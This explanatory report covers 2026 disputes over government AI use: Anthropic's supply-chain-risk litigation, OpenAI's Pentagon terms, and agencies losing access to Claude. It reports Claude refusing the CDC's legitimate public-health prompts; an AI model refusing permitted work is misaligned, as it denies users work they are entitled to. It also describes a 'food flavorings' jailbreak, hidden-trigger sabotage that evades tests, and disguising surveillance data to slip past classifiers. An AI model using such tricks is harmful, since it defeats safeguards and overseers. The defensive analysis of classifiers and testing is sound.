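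In the last part of the case, which concerned the contract, Michael argued that Anthropic was trying to use its two limits to give itself "an operational veto". Part of the evidence was a meeting on 4 December 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander who needs an answer in minutes cannot plan around such a call.

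Michael's other example was a real operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in it, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and the contractor as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military.

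The veto argument does not need a technical switch, because a contractor that has agreed to Anthropic's policy may hesitate or call its lawyers when it is unsure whether one of the limits covers a mission. After Judge Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the government, made a version of this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

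### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", and its sworn statements explained why it could not access a copy of the model once delivered. The government did not contest this account. The Department had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology already on its systems for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it did not claim in court to have found any.

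Anthropic answered the argument about hidden changes before delivery by saying that the Department tests every new version on the kinds of tasks it intends to use it for. The strength of this answer depends on the change. Suppose Anthropic trained a model to refuse a type of work that made up 3% of the Department's requests. Testers who drew 200 of the Department's requests at random would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one that the model refused, so they would almost certainly notice the change.

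A model that did the same work slightly worse, without refusing, would be harder to catch, and tests might never set off a rare trigger. But a company would have to plant such a trigger on purpose and keep it secret from its customer. The government pointed to nothing that suggested Anthropic had done this or meant to. The limits Anthropic had defended in public were ones it had openly written into a contract. The restrictions the Department most plausibly had to fear from Anthropic were broad refusals based on its stated principles, which are the easiest to find in tests.

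Anthropic also pointed out that the Department decides whether and when to accept a new version. If it dislikes a new model, it can keep the old one or go to another vendor, and Amodei had offered several times to help with such a move. This protects the Department against a sudden change. It helps less when the Department needs a newer model, because it would still have to trust whichever company built the replacement, and that company's weights would be just as hard to interpret. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

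On the supposed veto, Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. The phone call would have been a way for the Department to get an exception. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. Even so, an offer to grant exceptions by phone leaves the decision in those cases with the vendor, and a military planner would understandably object to that.

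Lin also found it hard to reconcile the designation with what the government did afterwards. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports from about that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would want a dangerous supplier's newest model for such work.

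### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The laws define a supply chain risk in different words, which accounts for much of the difference between the rulings.

The older law, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from a 2010 effort to protect military systems from tampered technology. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" the system. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

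| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September | Judge Henderson's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law applied | Section 3252 | 2018 Act | 2018 Act |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage by an adversary | Any person's manipulation of a product's function, whatever the motive | Intentionally subversive and deceptive acts |
| Anthropic's open restrictions | Outside the law | Within the law | Outside the law |
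| Outcome | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation | Would not have applied the law to Anthropic |

Lin read section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She accepted that many defence IT suppliers could try to add unwanted functions to their systems undetected, and she did not find that vendors' updates are safe. But she objected that this was true of suppliers in general, and that the government's only complaints specific to Anthropic were that it had asked questions and aired the dispute in public. If that were enough, the Department could label any stubborn supplier an enemy.

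She also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. An earlier hearing could have cleared up what she called a core misunderstanding of how the technology works. The Department also had not shown that it considered milder measures, as the law requires. She wrote that concerns about future models were not urgent, because the Department decides when to deploy them.

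FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that Michael said within days of the ruling that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. The ruling had set aside only the designation under section 3252. The designation under the 2018 Act remained because the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend it during the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

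On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the definition in the 2018 Act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that have stopped it from doing things government users asked for. The majority read this as manipulating the product in a way that can deny its function. It held to this view even though the Department's copies were out of Anthropic's reach, because the Department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and Anthropic shapes each new version.

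The majority let Hegseth choose "a clean break" over a detailed study of every use of Claude by every contractor. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since had a chance to respond and the Department had rejected its objections on 3 June. The majority came close to contradicting Lin on the government's motive. She had found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority found that it acted because the company refused a contract term. But the majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252.

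Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and could see no evidence of malice. Her dissent focused on the word "manipulate", which appears in the 2018 Act beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson reasoned that, alongside those terms, it means something subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

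The majority had the stronger technical argument on one point. Lin answered that the Department can refuse a future model, but this does little to explain how it could tell which ones to refuse. However, the majority's reasoning applies to nearly every closed model on the market, because their developers all train refusals into them. Under its cloud-only agreement with the Department, OpenAI can also update its classifiers while the model is in use. If motive does not matter, Anthropic differs mainly in having refused a contract term, and a company that accepted the term could still train whatever it liked into its model.

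CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, so its view was predictable, but its members do have to decide what their own products may refuse to do.

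On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court rather than a three-judge panel. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favourable to the executive, which is a small number to predict from. The designation under the 2018 Act stands until the full court acts.

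### Accepting the next version

On a sealed network, the customer controls which model is in use, but repairs are slower and the vendor can give less help in finding faults. OpenAI discovered the sycophancy in GPT-4o from a weekend's usage data and had begun to restore the old version by Monday. Anthropic gets no such data from a classified network. If Claude Gov began agreeing too readily with analysts' assessments, an analyst would have to notice, and the Department would have to describe the problem to Anthropic without revealing secrets. The operator could restore the previous version quickly if it had kept a copy. If that version had the same fault, the Department would have to wait for a new model and another round of tests.

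It would also have to take the model it was waiting for partly on trust. The Department tried to deal with this by demanding a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Such a clause can settle what the customer is allowed to do and give it someone to sue, but it cannot show what the developer trained into the weights. The government made this argument when it said that Anthropic might alter a model regardless of the Department's contractual rights.

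Better tests would help more. The Department could keep a set of prompts that no vendor has seen, run the old and new versions on it, and look for lawful tasks that the new one refuses or does worse. It could ask vendors to list the refusals they have trained in, to guide its testers. It could also keep a second vendor's model approved and ready, which would make it easier to reject a new version it had doubts about. None of these measures would reliably find a rare trigger that a vendor had deliberately hidden. An open-weight model would let the Department remove refusals itself, but the Department would still be unable to interpret the weights.

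## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Department of War's classified networks. OpenAI wanted to keep running its own safeguards after delivery, whereas Anthropic loses control of Claude once it delivers a copy. OpenAI posted the main public account of the terms, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), on 28 February and amended it on 2 March.

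### The terms

The Department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", much the same wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless names three forbidden uses, which it calls red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It relies on four protections:

- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not install them on edge devices, meaning computers out in the field, such as those on board a drone.
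- OpenAI runs the "safety stack", its name for the safeguards around the models. It can update the classifiers and will not supply a model without safety training.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the Department use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.
- If the Department breaks the contract, OpenAI can terminate it.

The published contract language is narrower than the red lines. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stood at signing, so a later policy change would not loosen them. However, the only dated policy in the published passage is a 2023 directive, cited for its testing requirements. A court might have to decide whether the human-control clause is also fixed at signing.

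The surveillance clause drew more criticism, because government agencies can buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers. When someone on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse such data at scale, an OpenAI official replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept (2026) called this false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report. The 2 March amendment forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a day later that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not signed it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, some lawyers still worried that words such as "deliberate" would permit surveillance that the government called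 incidental.

### What has happened since

OpenAI signed the agreement before its details were settled. The company's national security policy lead said that week that the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", with three months set aside to finish them. At about the same time, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks. They were apparently ready by September. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes tools from the Department's AI contracts as in use across those networks.

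The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. OpenAI's contract of 27 February allows its engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section, which might show what OpenAI can see and stop.

In another of the papers, the Department asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI and the Department both call the paper a draft, and that OpenAI says it rejected the phrase. But on 6 February the two sides had signed a paper that appears to accept that version of the contract. A government lawyer confirmed that the version was final, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright,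 had requested only final documents. The papers don't settle whether the version was final, but they show that the Department wanted a model that rarely refused, which would leave more of the safety work to the classifiers.

Neither OpenAI nor the Department appears to have published how many requests the classifiers have blocked or how long an update takes to reach a classified network. A separate project suggests that government deployment can be slow even when the vendor hosts the model. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for unclassified military work on 9 February (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but the Department approved it only on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

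### Patching a jailbreak without retraining the model

OpenAI has not described the classifiers it runs for the Department, but Anthropic has published a detailed account of the constitutional classifiers it uses on its own service. They screen for content that would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The constitution is a list of rules in plain language, for example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model turns the rules into example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those conversations.

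Suppose attackers find that they can get weapons advice by telling the model to call the ingredients "food flavorings", a trick that worked in Anthropic's tests. A vendor can respond in four steps:

1. Detect the trick, through paid testers, outside reports or its own monitoring.
2. Generate examples. A language model writes many variants of the attack, with other code words and other topics, and some harmless look-alikes, such as real questions about vanilla extract.
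3. Retrain the classifier on the old and new examples, and set its threshold so that it flags only a small share of ordinary conversations.
4. Deploy it. The vendor can first run the new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, count the flags, and then switch it on for every customer.

*Rapid Response* (2024) tested the middle steps. It used a language model to generate variants from one example of each jailbreak strategy, then trained a guard model, a classifier that screens requests, on the results. This cut the success rate of the same strategies more than 240-fold and that of unfamiliar variants more than 15-fold. Generating more variants generally improved the defence.

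Because the main model stays the same, a hospital would not need to validate its summaries again. The hospital should still check that the new classifier lets through legitimate questions, such as those about poisoning.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of about 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant.

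More training examples would probably not have fixed the flavouring trick in that first version. One classifier read the request and another read the answer, and an answer about mixing food flavourings looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the request setting up the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its request.

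The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one reads every exchange and passes about 10% to the larger one. It costs about a third as much to run, so together they cost about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of what the larger one would cost on all traffic.

The final version starts with a linear probe, which needs even less compute. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies the activations a by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the sum into a probability of harm, p = σ(w·a + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier.

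| System | Serious jailbreaks found by testers | Added computing cost | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version (separate classifiers) | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 50% above the first version | not reported on live traffic |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier | not reported on live traffic |
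| Two-stage system with probes | 1 in 198,000 | about 1% | 0.05% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer by the researchers' scoring. The trend is encouraging, but it is based on 21 jailbreaks in total, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty for testers during that period. Experts outside the bounty programme also found jailbreaks that worked on every question against the two-stage system without probes, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

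A probe reads a model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use one, and each new model needs its own probe. For a sealed enclave, the vendor would have to deliver a probe with each version and depend on the enclave's operator to install any update. A hospital with an open-weight model can run a guard model beside it, but the hospital has to keep the guard model up to date.

### Whether hosting makes the limits enforceable

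OpenAI claims that its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He had just lost the Department's business to OpenAI, and he gave no measurements to support the percentages. Fortune (2026) reported that he apologised after the memo leaked, but his technical argument is still serious.

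Amodei pointed out that a model lacks information about whether a human will review its output, whether the data it analyses is about Americans or foreigners, and whether anyone consented to its collection. A user can also lie about the data. An analyst might upload 4,000 phone-location records and ask which phones visited the same three buildings in one week. The request may be lawful if the phones belong to a foreign army unit, but it crosses a red line if they belong to American protesters. A classifier might detect coordinates in Ohio, but not if the analyst has replaced them with labels such as "building A".

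Weapons advice is easier for a classifier to detect than surveillance because the dangerous content is in the conversation itself. Anthropic's block rates come from tests on that kind of content, so they are weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect surveillance.

False alarms add to the difficulty. If the Department sent a million requests a day and ten of them were forbidden surveillance, a classifier that caught all ten and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the rest would produce about 510 flags. About 2% of those flags would be correct. A small team could review that many if it could find out where the data came from and what the analyst planned to do with it.

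OpenAI responds that it does not rely on classifiers alone. A vendor that hosts the model can look across many requests and notice, for example, an account that uploads a new batch of Americans' location records every morning. A cleared engineer who works with the analysts may know what a task is for. OpenAI can also end the contract and stop serving the model, whereas Anthropic cannot shut off a copy of Claude it has delivered. These safeguards are stronger than a usage policy whose compliance the vendor cannot check. Their effect depends on what OpenAI's staff may see and whether they can halt a use, which the public terms do not specify.

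OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is plausible for a drone that has to pick targets while an enemy jams its radio link. But a model in a data centre can still draw up a list of targets, and it cannot detect whether an officer studies each name or approves the whole list in a minute.

Enforcement also requires a vendor that is willing to upset its customer. Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company does not get to decide how the Pentagon uses its technology. At the same meeting, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026), he said he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys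 them". The government had also just punished another supplier that held to its limits. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told The Intercept that OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake", or might understand the contract differently from the Department, and he thought either would be bad.

The Department also took a risk by giving OpenAI the right to update its classifiers, since a badly tuned update could block lawful requests in the middle of a mission. The Department had accused Anthropic of being able to interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic could not do that, but OpenAI's right to update its classifiers comes much closer to that power.

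### What the vendor gets to read

A vendor's classifiers can screen only the text they process, and the vendor must also store that text to find patterns that build up over weeks. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how long it keeps the Department's prompts. In 2025, it normally kept ordinary API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days in abuse-detection logs, which authorised staff could read during an investigation.

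On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and it wanted to look for copies of its journalism in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. Its duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside.

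The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the university version ChatGPT Edu, or API customers whose requests went through zero-retention endpoints. If a doctor pasted a patient's history into a personal Plus account that June and then deleted the chat, OpenAI had to keep a copy. OpenAI would have had no stored chat to preserve if the hospital had sent the history through a zero-retention endpoint.

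Zero retention means that the vendor processes the text to produce an answer and then does not store it. OpenAI has to approve a customer for these terms, and features that need storage, such as saved conversations, may be unavailable or not covered. There are exceptions to zero retention, such as for images that OpenAI's scanners flag as child sexual abuse material. Classifiers can still screen requests as they pass through, so customers on these terms also benefit from new jailbreak patches.

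However, the vendor cannot search last month's conversations for earlier uses of the same jailbreak or spot misuse that shows up only over many requests. If a hospital reported that its summaries began omitting allergies a week ago, the vendor would have no copies to examine, and the hospital would have to supply examples from its own logs. A court can order the hospital to preserve those logs too.

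## How US civilian agencies lost access to Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its two limits on military use. Civilian agencies mainly used Claude as a hosted service, either directly from Anthropic or through another company's platform, and several cut off their staff's access that day. The agencies shut off the service themselves because of the order, and Anthropic did not withdraw it.

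### The first week

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m., Trump told agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". Civilian officials had to guess whether they had to stop immediately or had six months. The government had still not issued instructions for all agencies by early April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

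The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chose the strict reading. It had given Claude to all its staff only in December, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year. Less than an hour after Trump's post, its AI leaders received notice that the department was disabling Claude. The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) quotes an HHS leader who said that thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and that "everybody's work was lost". The chats, at least, were not permanently lost. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that HHS promised in its first email to preserve users' history, and staff regained access to their old conversations in April.

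The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, ran a shared platform called USAi where agencies could try several companies' models. GSA suspended every Anthropic model on the platform in a single decision, so all the agencies that used Claude through USAi lost that access.

Judge Rita Lin's August ruling for the Northern District of California gives the dates when agencies acted. The table adds the alternatives that agencies and reporters described.

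| Agency | What it did | What staff had instead |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | 27 February: suspended Claude on USAi | Other companies' models on USAi |
| HHS | 27 February: announced it was disabling Claude | ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini |
| Office of Personnel Management | 27 February: blocked access | No replacement reported; its use was still a trial |
| State Department | From 27 February: cancelled Anthropic's services | GPT-4.1 in its own chatbot, StateChat |
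| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 28 February: refused a request to authorise a Claude model | No replacement reported |
| Treasury | 2 March: announced it was ending all use; Claude gone by the end of the week | OpenAI's Codex and Gemini, with xAI's Grok in testing |
| Veterans Affairs | 3 March: suspended access until further guidance | No replacement reported |

Other agencies were slower or less clear. NASA said it would meet a six-month deadline, although it ended at least some access around the same time. Nearly three weeks after the order, an AI adviser at another civilian agency told The Hill that "nobody has clear answers".

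### What staff used instead

Treasury reported the easiest switch. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* says about 100 Treasury engineers had used Claude to write code, and a spokesman said they had moved to other tools easily. This is plausible, since programmers can take the same code to another assistant and run the same tests on it, but the claim comes from the department itself, which was describing how well it had carried out a presidential order.

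The State Department switched StateChat, the chatbot that thousands of its staff use to summarise, draft and translate, to an older model. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ran to June 2025, with GPT-4.1, whose data stopped 13 months earlier, in May 2024. For example, GPT-4.1 could not help a diplomat with the aftermath of the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria in December 2024 unless someone supplied newer documents.

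The State Department's memo, quoted in Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*, said StateChat would use GPT-4.1 "for now". OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August, so the department was not moving to OpenAI's best model. Its public statement did not explain the choice, but GPT-4.1 may have been the OpenAI model it had already approved. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down GPT-4.1, so if StateChat still uses it, the department will soon have to switch again.

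State Department staff who had built their own assistants on Claude inside the department's system had until 6 March, one week after the order, to move them to another approved model.

### Five weeks without Claude

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the order while the case continued, and gave the government seven days to seek relief from a higher court. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction took effect.

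GSA (2026) announced on 3 April that it was restoring Claude to its own chat tool and its purchasing schedule. Swift (2026) reported three days later that federal workers were receiving notices that they could use Claude again. According to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'*, HHS staff also got their previous conversations back. They had gone without Claude for about five weeks.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) returned the parties to their position on 27 February. It did not require anyone to resume using Claude, and agencies could still choose another supplier by lawful means. By then, one company that sold services to the Food and Drug Administration had already replaced Claude, for which it had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, with a competitor's model.

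In August Lin permanently barred enforcement of the order. A September ruling upheld the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk but did not bring back the civilian ban. Civilian access still depends partly on litigation, because the government's appeal against the preliminary injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

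### The military's slower exit

The copies of Claude on military networks stayed in use. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the Department for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in that period. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that US forces were using Anthropic products in operations in Iran. On 17 March, it says, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off them.

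The military kept Claude because the order gave it time. Its sealed networks did prevent Anthropic from switching Claude off, but Anthropic never tried to and had offered to help with the move. HHS could also have kept its hosted service for six months if it had read the order as NASA did.

The type of deployment affected how long a replacement took. An administrator can disable a hosted service for a whole department in an afternoon, and staff can switch to ChatGPT if the department already has it. On a classified network, the Department has to bring in another model and run acceptance tests before anyone can rely on it. MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael expected a smooth transition because the Department used models from several companies. In April the government told Lin that the Department would continue moving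 to other providers despite her injunction, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026).

### The CDC's refused prompts

In 2025 the CDC, part of HHS, had access to Claude but could not use it for all its work because the commercial version refused some prompts. Lin's ruling does not describe these prompts. They may have looked like the requests for help with biological weapons that Anthropic's safeguards are meant to stop, since a public health agency has good reasons to ask how a dangerous pathogen spreads.

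The CDC could not change those safeguards itself, so it had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to adjust the agency's access. The fix probably took some time, since Anthropic was still calling the issue "almost resolved" in one of the emails it exchanged with the Department of War from December 2025 onwards.

Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The case still shows a risk of relying on hosted models. A vendor sets its safeguards for millions of customers, so an institution with unusual but legitimate work may need an exception that only the vendor can grant. The CDC got one, but a small hospital with a poisons unit might wait longer.

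### What a local model would have changed

If HHS had been running an open-weight model on its own servers in February 2026, it would have had no supplier account to close, and its staff's conversations would have been stored in its own database. Its engineers could also have adjusted the model if it refused public health questions, though they would have been responsible for any protection they removed.

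Running an open-weight model locally would not have protected HHS from the president, who can forbid agencies to use one as easily as a hosted model. If he had done so, the department's administrators would have had to shut down the software serving it. Trump's order covered only one company's technology, so it did not affect other developers' models, including hosted ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini. HHS needed a permitted alternative that afternoon, hosted or local.

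A local copy protects better against orders aimed at the vendor. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing cybersecurity concerns, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to take both down for everyone, days after introducing them, Newsday reports. The restrictions lasted weeks. When they ended, Fable 5 became widely available, but only US organisations approved by the government could use Mythos 5. A foreign ministry that had already moved its work to Fable 5 would have lost access overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. Such an order could not have removed an open-weight model from the ministry's own machines.

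The International Criminal Court in The Hague had a similar fear about ordinary office software. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it acknowledged a process that ended with Khan being disconnected.

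That October, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. An institution can run openDesk on its own machines or have a European firm host it. Either option would make it harder for US sanctions to interrupt the court's email through a supplier, but the sanctions could still affect its staff's bank accounts and its other American suppliers. The same reasoning applies to a court that uses an AI model hosted by an American company.

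### Planning for the loss of a model

State and HHS could offer their staff alternatives within days because they already had other companies' models in place. A source told FedScoop that the order vindicated State's decision to build StateChat on several models. NASA had one chatbot in a pilot and another in planning, both listed as using Claude Sonnet 3.5, and it was unclear whether it could quickly move either to another model.

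An approved second model can still be a poor substitute. An agency can check this in advance by running both models on, say, 200 real tasks with answers its own experts have marked, and repeating the test whenever either model changes. If the second model fails 10% of the tasks, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the test would detect a much worse model but could miss a slightly worse one. The State Department could have used such a test to learn which of its tasks depended on knowledge from after May 2024, and attached newer documents to those tasks before the switch.

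*U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft's advice to contractors, warns that agencies with Claude built into their work would have to rework their tools, pipelines and prompts for other models. This is easier if the agency stores its instructions, test cases and reference documents outside the vendor's product, along with a version of each prompt that already works on a second model. Staff also need regular exports of their conversations so that they don't have to make them in a few hours, as HHS employees did.

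An agency also has to know where it uses a model. On 2 March, three days after the shutdown, HHS asked its divisions to identify their dependencies on Claude. Treasury's public list of AI uses for 2025 did not mention Claude, although about 100 engineers were using it. Veterans Affairs used Claude through an Andesite AI product that helped its security staff investigate possible intrusions. Contracts can require such suppliers to name the model they use, give notice before changing it, and keep a replacement ready.

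Notice from the model's own vendor helps with ordinary retirements, though 60 days may be too few. It would have done little in February, when the agencies themselves cut off access, or in June, when Anthropic was responding to a government order. For cases like these, a contract should cover how long the vendor keeps the customer's data after access stops, in what format it returns the data, and who pays for the move. HHS's staff recovered their conversations because the service had kept them, but an agency that never regains access would need the right to collect them.

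## Closed models on customers' own machines: Los Alamos and Google Distributed Cloud

An institution that wants a model no outsider can switch off usually has to choose an open-weight one, because developers rarely let the weights of their best closed models leave their own or their cloud partners' data centres. The copies of Claude on US classified networks are one exception. Two others put the weights on the customer's own premises. OpenAI delivered its reasoning model o3 to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Google sells Gemini models that customers can run in their own data centres.

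### Locked briefcases at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement under which OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1 or a related model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Researchers at two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

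Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing o3's weights. The laboratory's supercomputer, Venado, has no link to the wider internet. Scientists type questions at their desks much as they would in ChatGPT, and the laboratory's director of high-performance computing, Gary Grider, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

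They first used the model for many kinds of science. In late August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network, where it would support work such as studying how plutonium ages. The move cut off some unclassified projects. Partly to make up for this, the laboratory plans two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. Vox expected them in the summer of 2026, but in mid-July the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) still described them as planned.

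Los Alamos holds a copy of the weights, so OpenAI can neither withdraw o3 from Venado nor replace it remotely. Any new version has to be brought in from outside, as the first one was. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, about a month before the briefcases arrived. The August announcement called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although GPT-5 had come out three weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) mentions "advanced reasoning models" on Venado that December, without naming versions. There seems to be no public schedule for deliveries.

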